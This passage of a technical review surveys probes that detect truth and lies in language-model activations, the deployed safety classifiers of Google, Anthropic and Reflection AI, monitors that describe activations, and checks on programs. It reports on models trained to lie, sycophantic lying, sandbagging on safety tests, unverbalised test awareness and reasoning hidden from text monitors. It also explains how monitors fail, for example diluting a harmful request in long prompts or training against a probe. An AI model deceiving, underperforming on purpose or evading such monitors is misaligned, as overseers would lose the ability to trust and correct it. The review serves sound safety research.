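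*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later proposed four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Coherence means that the scores are logically consistent, so that, for example, a statement and its negation don't both count as true. Uniformity means that the same representation works across subjects. Negation tests help assess coherence, and experiments that edit activations help assess use. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as an empirical question, and neither paper denies that they do.

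A signal that is reliably wrong can still be used to predict whether an answer is right, because it can be reversed. It is a serious problem for detecting lies, however, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and the signal may not track that belief.

### Realistic text and rewording

Early datasets also contained false statements that few models would ever write. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, give the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got nearly the same results. The best layer for curated sentences may not be the best for a model's own text. In their repeat, OPT-6.7b's 20th layer was best for curated sentences but reached only 60% on sentences the model had written, compared with 64% for the last layer.

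Servedio and colleagues then built harder datasets. In each true sentence, such as one about a company's industry, they replaced the true value with every other value from the same table. They then measured the perplexity of each version, which is low when a model finds the text probable. They favoured false versions with low perplexity, so a probe that merely detects improbable text should do worse. If the true version did not also have low perplexity, they dropped the fact, assuming the model didn't know it. They built a second dataset from the model's own answers to quiz questions. They report that the earlier findings partly held up, but that getting a probe to work on text written by a model remained difficult.

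A probe can fail on new text because it learned the wrong feature or because the activations no longer separate true from false. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes by training and testing new probes on altered text, using ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech, negated the statements, or translated them into French and Spanish.

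On Azaria and Mitchell's original sentences, linear probes, neural network probes and P(True) all had an AUROC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B. All three scores fell as the text became less probable under the model, and P(True) fell fastest. Restricting the test to exam questions that the model answered correctly raised the scores but did not slow the decline. The probes were no more robust in larger models, and the neural network's scores fell faster with the largest Llama model than with the smaller ones. P(True) became slightly more robust with size.

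Negation was an exception, because a neural network trained on negated sentences classified them as well as the originals. The activations therefore still separated true negated sentences from false ones, and the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found came from what their probe had learned.

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is itself brittle. This goes a little further than the experiment allows, because a typo can damage the name that a fact depends on, and a probe that reads only the last token will miss information at an earlier one. The result is equally bad for someone who relies on such a probe, whichever explanation is right.

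Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested more ordinary changes one at a time. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in the style of a textbook, a patient, a doctor's shorthand notes and a casual internet user. Linear probes trained on the textbook versions had an average AUROC of 0.775 across four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

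| Change from the training data | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| New medical specialty | 0.03 |
| New writing style | 0.10 |
| Questions from MMLU's medical subjects | 0.12 |
| Questions from MedMCQA, a set of Indian entrance exam questions | 0.21 |

The figure for writing style somewhat overstates how well the probes work, because Mishra and colleagues reported the layer that did best on each style's test questions, which nobody could know in advance. Under three rules for choosing the layer, the drop ranged from 0.08 to 0.16. At 0.16, the drop for a new style would be larger than the drop for moving to the MMLU questions.

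The large drop on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the format of the training questions barely changed the AUROC (0.561 before, 0.559 after). Differences in specialty and style were also too small to explain the drop. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect that it comes from how the exam writers wrote the wrong answers, but they did not test this directly.

Training the probe on all four styles recovered an average of 0.06 on the three new styles. The probe also rejected correct sentences that contained an explicit negation, an error seen before. On the two largest models, P(True) did about as well as the probe, and its performance fell less when the style changed.

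### Training on more varied material

If a probe trained on one dataset learns that dataset's peculiarities, training it on many datasets should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, began by measuring how well a probe trained on one dataset works on others. They trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and it was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions. Its accuracy on eight other datasets averaged 54%, worse than the 63% from asking the model whether each answer was correct.

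They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets. Those eight involved quiz questions, summaries and completing stories or sentences, and the training data included none of these three kinds of task.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | LLaMA-2-13B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 64.8% | 59.1% | 72.7% |
| Probability of the answer | 60.9% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
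| Logistic regression probe | 69.2% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Difference-of-means probe | 70.5% | 77.1% | 73.9% |

The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. The probe's lead over asking the model varied widely. It was largest for Mistral-7B, a base model not tuned to follow instructions, and only 1.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter chat model. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the same data reached 77.7%, better than either probe.

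Liu, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write the false answers for many of their training and test datasets, but took the true answers from the original datasets. This could inflate the probes' results, because a probe that detected something about GPT-4's wording would appear to detect falsehood on unseen tasks.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether truthfulness probes transfer between kinds of truth. They collected true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. They also built two datasets of lies.

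In one test, Llama-3.3-70B first answered science and maths questions without any context. It then got the same questions from a user who claimed relevant expertise and stated an answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, the researchers counted this as a sycophantic lie, meaning a lie told to please the user.

In the other, the researchers put true and false statements after a prompt instructing the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects falsehoods, so the researchers labelled the true statements as lies, which they call expectation-inverted lying.

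Linear probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, but were close to chance on both datasets of lies. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted lies had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary statements.

An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that something the probe learned did transfer, but with the ranking reversed. In the expectation-inverted data, false statements are labelled "honest", so a probe that detects literal truth there will learn it with the sign reversed and then rank ordinary false statements above true ones. The probe seems to have learned partly this reversed truth signal and partly something else.

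A probe trained on all the datasets together scored highly on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that some directions represent truth in general and others represent only one kind of truth. But joint training could also succeed without any shared representation. For example, if truth in one domain changes only the first number of an activation, and truth in another changes only the second, the direction (1, 1) will classify both.

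Ying and colleagues edited activations in an 8-billion-parameter model. On average, shifts along directions specific to one domain raised the probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by about 5%, while a shift along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. To explain this, they raise a similar possibility, that the general direction is only a blend of several specific ones. If so, the model may never use the blend itself, and the general direction would fail Harding's condition of use. It could still be good for monitoring. However, the probe trained on everything had seen examples from every dataset in the test, so its scores don't predict how well it would detect a new kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that such lies may evade even broadly trained detectors.

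They also found that the ordinary cosine between two probes' directions explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe worked on the other's data, while a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test activations explained 98%. The weighted cosine is in effect the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test material. The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of a near-perfect probe will almost inevitably classify well. But the comparison does show that ordinary cosines can mislead, so the average of 0.12 that Lee and colleagues found between datasets doesn't by itself prove that their probes detected different things.

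### Four classes instead of two

Another approach changes the labels so that a probe can't rely on shortcuts such as answer length. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* does this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The probe reads the activation at that word and predicts whether the word is the right verdict.

| Class | The answer is | Word added | Label |
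|---|---|---|---|
| CT | Correct | True | 1 |
| CF | Correct | False | 0 |
| WT | Wrong | True | 0 |
| WF | Wrong | False | 1 |

The training data contain equal numbers of each class. Even if nearly all the long answers are wrong, an answer's length predicts the label no better than chance, because half of the long answers come with "True" and have the label 0, and half come with "False" and have the label 1. The same is true of the answer's style and the question's difficulty. The added word alone doesn't predict the label either, because "True" is the right verdict half the time.

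Small neural networks trained this way on TriviaQA transferred to two other question sets, HaluEval and PopQA, without retraining. The binary probes in this comparison had the same design but read the end of the answer and used ordinary correct-or-wrong labels. The figures are AUROCs.

| Model | HaluEval, four-class | HaluEval, binary | PopQA, four-class | PopQA, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
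| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The four-class probe did better in five of the six comparisons. On TriviaQA itself, the binary probe did better for Gemma and Llama, as one would expect if it relied on peculiarities of that dataset.

A probe can still use a shortcut such as answer length by combining it with the added word. Consider the rule "output 1 for a short answer with 'True' or a long answer with 'False'". If length predicts correctness 70% of the time, this rule gets 70% of the labels right. A neural network can express such a rule, but a weighted sum of length and the added word can't. On TriviaQA, the neural networks beat the best linear probes by 0.05 to 0.10. This could mean that correctness has a complex representation or that the networks found a rule of this kind. According to the paper, the second explanation can't be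 ruled out.

The two probes also differ in when they read the activation, as well as in their labels. The binary probe reads it before any verdict appears, whereas the four-class probe reads it after the language model has processed a claim that the answer is true or false. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading the activation later rather than from the labels. Even with the improvement, an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.74 is modest, and none of the models had more than about 3 billion parameters.

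### Deliberate lies

A probe for lies must distinguish false statements the model takes to be false from those it mistakenly takes to be true. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They trained one probe on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, and another on responses to simple role-play scenarios. The tests involved more elaborate deception, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation.

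The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. Those ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, and the false positive rate may be higher for honest replies in situations where a model might deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

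Earlier deception probes also failed when Ying and colleagues tested them on their own two datasets of lies. One possible reason is that a probe trained on contrasting instructions learns to detect the instruction to deceive instead of the lie. Every prompt in the expectation-inverted data contains that instruction, so detecting it would not help tell one statement from another.

It is also debatable whether these two datasets contain lies. A model that says something true when asked to play a dishonest person has failed to play the part, but it hasn't deceived anyone about the world. The sycophantic answers are lies only if the model still believes its first answer when it adopts the user's. But an answer from a user with a doctorate in mathematics is some evidence about a maths question, so the model may have changed its mind. In that case, a probe of its beliefs should not detect a lie.

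Ying and colleagues' method of building the pairs makes this hard to settle, but a comparison between models suggests that training plays a part. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before the model was trained to be an assistant and 0.62 afterwards. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure fell from 0.74 to 0.59. So the same probe may work less well on an assistant than on its base model.

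*Did You Lie* distinguishes lies that models are prompted to tell from lies they are trained to tell. The researchers trained 13 reasoning models to lie and found evidence in the models' written reasoning that they believed something other than what they stated. They also collected a broad range of prompted lies and compared four detectors: a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, a classifier based on token probabilities, a probe from Goldowsky-Dill's organisation, Apollo Research, and a new probe of their own.

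The detectors improved on prompted lies as the models became more capable. The probes and the probability classifier got sharply worse when training had instilled the lying. The tests with high scores mostly use models prompted to deceive, but models that training has made deceptive are more worrying. The researchers conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about when a model is lying, though they may be useful alongside other tools.

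These 13 models learned to lie, but not to evade a particular detector. If developers train a model against a probe's score, the probe may become even less informative, because the model can lower the score by changing its activations while still lying.

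## How is unsafe output detected, from LaMDA to today's deployed probes?

People or language models can usually tell from the conversation alone whether a response breaks a safety policy, so a company can get as many labeled examples as it is willing to pay for. Lies are harder to label because they depend on what the model takes to be true, which nobody can observe directly. Several companies now use classifiers trained on safety labels to check live traffic. Google built an early one into its dialogue model LaMDA in 2022.

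### LaMDA's safety ratings

Thoppilan and colleagues collected 8,000 dialogues between LaMDA and crowdworkers, with 48,000 turns in total. The crowdworkers chatted about anything they liked in some dialogues, and in others raised sensitive topics or tried to provoke harmful replies. Other crowdworkers then rated each reply against the safety objectives, which covered risks of harm, unjust treatment of groups, and misinformation. A reply scored 1 if at least two of three raters judged it safe, and 0 otherwise.

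LaMDA then learned to output these ratings as text. One training example is "What's up? RESPONSE not much. UNSAFE 0", where the final 0 means the reply is safe. This training adjusted the model only to predict the rating, not to write the reply. Scoring a new reply by the probability of that 0 takes little extra compute, because the same model has just written the reply and needs to process only a few more tokens.

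LaMDA writes several candidate replies and discards those whose safety probability is below a threshold. It ranks the rest by quality:

score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 3.25 and ranks above a reply with 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4, which scores 3.0. With equal weights, the second reply would rank higher. Safety doesn't affect the ranking, so a lively reply that barely passes the safety threshold can rank above a duller one that is almost certainly safe.

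The table shows the share of replies that crowdworkers rated as safe. The test used 1,458 turns from dialogues in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies, so unsafe replies would be rarer in ordinary use.

| Parameters | Pre-training only | After all fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 84.8% | 93.8% |
| 8 billion | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 137 billion | 88.0% | 95.2% |

Making the pre-trained model almost 70 times larger raised its safety score by only 3.2 points, while fine-tuning the smallest model raised it by 9.0. Thoppilan and colleagues expected scale alone to do little, because pre-training teaches a model to imitate text that includes both safe and unsafe examples. They say scale helps significantly when combined with safety fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is weak. The largest fine-tuned model scored 1.4 points higher than the smallest, a difference of about 20 replies,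 and the middle one scored slightly lower than the smallest.

These scores measure the whole system's replies, so they don't show how accurate the classifier was. Besides filtering replies, the classifier helped choose training data. The researchers used LaMDA's safety and quality ratings to select 800,000 of 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, and then trained LaMDA to write replies like those. The improvement in the table combines the effects of filtering and this training.

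The safety rating was not meant to catch factual errors in general, so Thoppilan and colleagues also measured groundedness. Among replies that made claims about the outside world, this was the share supported by a known source. They trained LaMDA to draft a reply, send queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and rewrite the draft to fit the results. If the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the final reply should say 35.

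The largest model reached a groundedness of 73.2% with these tools, up from 57.9% after pre-training alone. Fine-tuning for quality and safety had already raised groundedness to 67.9%, so looking facts up accounts for only part of the gain. The tools had a larger effect on the share of all replies that contained supported information, which rose from 50.5% to 62.3%. A grounded reply can still be false if its source is wrong, but a reader can check the source.

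Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their safety labels. The rating scale is coarse, as they say, because advice about retirement planning and a reply that condones violence both get a 0. Developers also can't use a single score to weigh one safety objective against another. The objectives reflect American norms, all the raters were in the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were overrepresented among them. Most of the people who tried to provoke LaMDA found common problems and missed rare ones, so the training data probably contained few examples of unusual harms.

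### A short request in a long prompt

Many newer safety classifiers are probes on hidden activations, and each covers a narrower kind of harm. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

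The probe scores the activation at each token of a prompt, then has to combine those scores into one. The simplest way is to average them. Suppose each token of a 50-token harmful request scores +5, and each token of ordinary code scores −1. The request averages +5 by itself, but adding 950 tokens of ordinary code lowers the average to (50 × 5 − 950 × 1)/1,000 = −0.7, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, which is enough to dilute almost any harmful request in this way.

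Taking the highest token score avoids this, because the maximum in the example stays +5 however much code surrounds the request. Kramár and colleagues' version, MultiMax, takes the highest token score for each of several sets of weights and adds those scores up.

Using the maximum token score causes a different problem, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 gets a high score by accident, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of containing such a token, but a prompt of 900,000 tokens almost certainly contains one. The researchers saw this problem with one MultiMax probe, which flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

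As a compromise, the researchers selected a probe that computes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. One stray token at +6 among nine at −1 doesn't trigger an alarm, because the plain average is −0.3, while any ten tokens from the harmful request still average +5.

The table compares these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to judge the requests. The attention probe averages over the whole prompt but learns which tokens to weight more. The researchers trained all four probes without long prompts, but the test included long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

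| Method | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The plain average looks acceptable on short prompts but is useless on long ones, and a test with only short prompts would miss this failure. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It missed only 1.3% of the long harmful prompts, but training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory.

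Across all tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, found a design with an error of 2.53%, which is not meaningfully different from the selected probe's. The work informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini.

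### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

The Gemini probe classifies a prompt before the model answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for Claude, which also monitors the reply and can stop it partway through. The system is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It evaluates the prompt and reply together because a reply may look harmless without the prompt.

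At each token, their linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer of the model. Using every layer worked best, and about 1.4% of harmful attempts got past the probe in a test on recorded conversations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier would take about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

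Training a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later turns harmful. Ordinary cross-entropy, applied at every token, would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, because half of its labels are "harmful". The probe should be able to give that paragraph a low probability instead.

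Cunningham and colleagues change the training in two ways. First, they replace the raw score at each token with the average over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag. Second, they give more weight to the tokens where this smoothed score *z* is high:

weight at token t = e^(z_t) / (sum of e^z over all scored tokens)

loss = sum over tokens of weight × cross-entropy

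If an exchange has only three scored tokens, with scores of −3, −2 and 4, their weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997, so the loss depends almost entirely on the last token.

| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe did well, because it scored the harmless opening low and gave a high score once the harm appeared. Equal weights still penalise it heavily for the low scores at the opening, while the new weights barely do. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm that would have cut off a legitimate reply, and the new weights penalise it almost three times as much as equal weights do.

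When deployed, the system replaces the 16-token average with a running average that gives older tokens steadily less weight, so it stores one number per conversation instead of 16. In tests, smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of harmful replies the probe missed, and using both worked best.

When the researchers set both to flag 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, the finished probe almost matched a classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did, which could be a nuisance for chemists and biologists. The researchers had also trained it on another classifier's scores, so it may reproduce any mistakes in them.

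### Which part of the session is harmful?

When a model works as an agent, a session can include hundreds of messages, commands and results. A user may make one harmful request, receive a refusal and go on to ordinary work. A monitor that labels the entire session harmful doesn't distinguish the harmful request from the refusal.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI therefore split each session into passages, such as one request or one action with the reasoning behind it, and labelled each passage separately. Their probe for cyber misuse reads one layer of the company's Beam model. It compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses these to update a running list of 128 numbers, which carries information forward from earlier messages. It then computes a score at each token from that list. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and the training data had more than a million labelled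 passages.

Probes trained on passage labels were much better at finding harmful requests than probes trained on session labels. The researchers compared probes of the same design using a version of AUROC that considers only false-alarm rates below 10% and gives 0.5 for random guessing. In one comparison, the passage-label probe scored 0.900 and the session-label probe scored 0.641. The session-label probe was slightly better at deciding whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against the passage-label probe's 0.947.

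The main test compared the probe with Kimi K3, a general language model that read the text of each passage along with what came before it. The researchers set the thresholds for both so that they flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in the validation data. These are the results on separate test data:

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
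| Harmful sessions caught | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe's 20-point lead comes from locating harm within sessions, since the two caught harmful sessions almost equally well at this setting. The probe also flagged more harmless passages, mostly in sessions that contained harm. It flagged 21% of the harmless passages in those sessions, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless sessions. Many of the disputed passages that the researchers read looked harmful to them, so part of the 10.8% may come from labeling errors.

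This comparison does not show that the activations contain information that the text lacks. The labels came from a language model that read only the text. The probe learned from a million of these labels, while Kimi K3 had only a prompt and one attempt at each passage. Fine-tuning a text classifier on the same labels would be a fairer test. On single requests outside any session, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe at low false-alarm rates.

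Someone running a service may care less about where the advantage comes from than about how much the probe slows the service. On a server with four graphics processors and 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the rate of output by 4.8%, or by 0.6% if it ran on an additional processor. False alarms were rarer in ordinary work than in the main test. At the same threshold, the probe flagged 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users (0.56%), while Kimi K3, which judged whole sessions in this test, flagged one.

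Determined attackers still succeed at times against all of these systems.

### Why rare harm calls for a cascade

Suppose a service receives a million requests, only 1,000 of them harmful, and its probe catches 93% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

- Harmful requests flagged: 0.93 × 1,000 = 930
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Total flags: 10,920, of which 8.5% are correct

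These rates are illustrative, and somewhat favorable for a difficult subject such as cybersecurity. When Alfano and colleagues tightened their threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless validation sessions, their probe detected only 65% of the harmful passages.

If the service refused everything the probe flagged, it would turn away almost 10,000 legitimate requests to stop 930 harmful ones. It can instead use a cascade, which sends the 10,920 flagged requests to a slower and more accurate classifier. This takes about 1% of the compute needed to run that classifier on all the traffic. If the second classifier recognises 90% of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it flags 837 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones, so 89% of the final flags are correct.

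That result depends on the second classifier making different mistakes from the probe. The harmless requests it receives are the ones the probe wrongly flagged, and it may wrongly flag many of them too. If it flags 20% of them instead of 1%, about 2,000 false alarms remain, and only 30% of the final flags are correct.

The cascade also misses more harmful requests than the probe alone, because the second classifier releases another 93 on top of the 70 that the probe lets through. The service can compensate by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm at the first stage now uses a little more computation instead of causing a refusal.

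Kramár and colleagues' system accepts a prompt if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and otherwise sends it to a language model. A cascade of their selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and overlap for most settings, so the evidence for the lower cost is stronger than the evidence for the lower error.

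Sending more prompts to the language model reduced the error only up to a point. Beyond that the error rose again, presumably because the language model's wrong answers were replacing correct ones from the probe. The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was also a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost.

Cunningham and colleagues use one threshold. The probe monitors every exchange, and when its score is high enough, the system also runs a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The first stage still counts at that point, because the final score is a weighted average of the two raw scores:

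final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Combining the probe with the small classifier helps because they make fairly independent mistakes. On recorded attempts to obtain harmful answers, their rankings agreed less than those of two external classifiers did. Their combination also let through fewer harmful replies than the two external classifiers together, and it used less compute. The researchers chose the weights for these combinations on the test data, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and the small classifier.

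The table compares four versions of Anthropic's system. The cost of the oldest is set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

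The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of this saving comes from the probe. The first cascade, which had no probe, and a more efficient large classifier reduced compute from 150 to 27.8. In that cascade, the smaller classifier read all the traffic and used about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no compute leaves 23% of 27.8, or 6.4. The probe also sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the large classifier instead of about 10%, which accounts for the rest of the fall to 3.5.

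The cheaper system refused slightly more requests, 50 in every 100,000 instead of 36. Cunningham and colleagues measured its refusals by running it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, starting in December 2025. They also report that it had the lowest rate of serious failures when people tried to defeat it. That ranking is less certain than the savings, because it compares one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts with two in 226,000 for the single exchange classifier.

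A cascade can have more than two stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic, with activation probes as "layer 0". They are followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. This system monitors for misbehaviour by the model, such as unauthorised actions, whereas the systems at Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI monitor for misuse by a user, so the difficulties with deception probes are more relevant to OpenAI's system. An agent's operator can also use an ordinary program to enforce fixed rules about which actions are allowed, without relying on a learned score.

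### Monitors that describe activations in words

Each of these probes detects one kind of harm that people defined and labelled in advance, so a new policy generally requires new labels and a new probe. A simpler alternative is to look for a single neuron, one unit inside a feedforward step, that already responds to the right kind of text. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by examining the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions of them, and their effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

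Another approach translates an activation into a readable sentence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) does this with two copies of the language model under study. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the reconstruction as close as possible, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Nobody has to label examples or decide beforehand what to look for.

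Anthropic used the method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions revealed cases where the model apparently recognised that it was being tested but its output did not mention this. A probe could have found such cases only if someone had thought to train one for them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supported these findings with independent methods.

That extra checking is necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The two copies could, in principle, learn to use a phrase that helps reconstruct an activation but would mislead a human reader. The researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on, but any particular sentence could still be wrong. A probe's score is easier to check because researchers can compare it with labels and measure how often it is wrong.

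Interest in these tools has grown because models' written output may be becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning only in their activations, a monitor that reads text will miss more of it.

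Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could be useful within about 18 months. Lindsey thinks the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

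## What does checking a program establish?

All the classifiers described so far produce a score, and a high score can still be wrong. When the output is a program, a computer can check it against a specification, and the strongest checks cover every input the program could receive.

### Four checks on one function

This Python function should sort a list of whole numbers. It sets aside the first number, sorts the smaller and larger numbers separately by calling itself, and joins the pieces.

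```
def sort(xs):
    if xs == []:
        return []
    first, rest = xs[0], xs[1:]
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < first]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x > first]
    return sort(smaller) + [first] + sort(larger)
```

The function has a bug that drops duplicates of the first number, because they are neither smaller nor larger than it. For example, [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2].

The simplest check is to run the function on examples with known answers. The function turns [3, 1, 2] into [1, 2, 3], so it passes that test, and it would pass any number of tests on lists without repeats. Passing shows only that the function is right on the inputs tested.

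Many coding benchmarks rely on tests of this kind. In SWE-bench, models write patches for reported problems in real software, and a patch counts as a solution if it passes the developers' tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that patches could pass all the developers' tests and still be incorrect. Running only the test files that the developers had changed in their own fix also noticeably inflated the results. The researchers couldn't tell whether a large share of the suspicious patches were correct, because the problem reports were too vague about what the software should do.

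Property-based testing replaces known answers with a general rule, such as "the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times". A testing program generates inputs and looks for one that breaks the rule. Whether it finds a bug depends on how it chooses the inputs. Suppose the bug appears only when a list contains a repeated number. If the testing program draws lists of three numbers at random from 1 to 10, 28% of the lists contain a repeat, and ten lists will expose the bug 96% of the time. If it draws from 1 to a million, only about three lists in a million contain a repeat, and a thousand lists will miss the bug 99.7% of the time.

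Generating test inputs is harder when a function accepts only certain inputs. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests functions that require, for example, a strictly increasing list of positive numbers, which random drawing almost never produces. Its tool detects common requirements like this and builds inputs that meet them.

A type checker examines the code without running it, and can establish that the function returns a list of whole numbers for every list of whole numbers. This is true but doesn't reveal the bug. Other static analyses rule out particular faults. The compiler for safe Rust, for instance, rejects code that could misuse memory. These guarantees cover all inputs but can allow many different behaviours. Chakraborty, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Neural Synthesis for SMT-Assisted Proof-Oriented Programming*, note that a function that always returns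 42 has the type "natural number to natural number".

A proof can show that a function behaves as specified on every input it accepts. In the programming language Dafny, a developer writes a precondition, which defines the inputs the function accepts, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the output. Dafny turns the code and these conditions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for proofs automatically. Verus does the same for a subset of Rust. In Lean, a person or a model supplies the proof, and a program called the kernel checks each step.

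To prove that the function sorts, one can argue by the length of the list:

- An empty list is already sorted.
- For a longer list, `smaller` and `larger` are both shorter than `xs`, so the proof may assume that the function sorts them correctly.
- The joined list is in order, because everything before `first` is smaller and everything after it is larger.
- The joined list has the same numbers as the input if every number in `rest` went into exactly one of the two lists.

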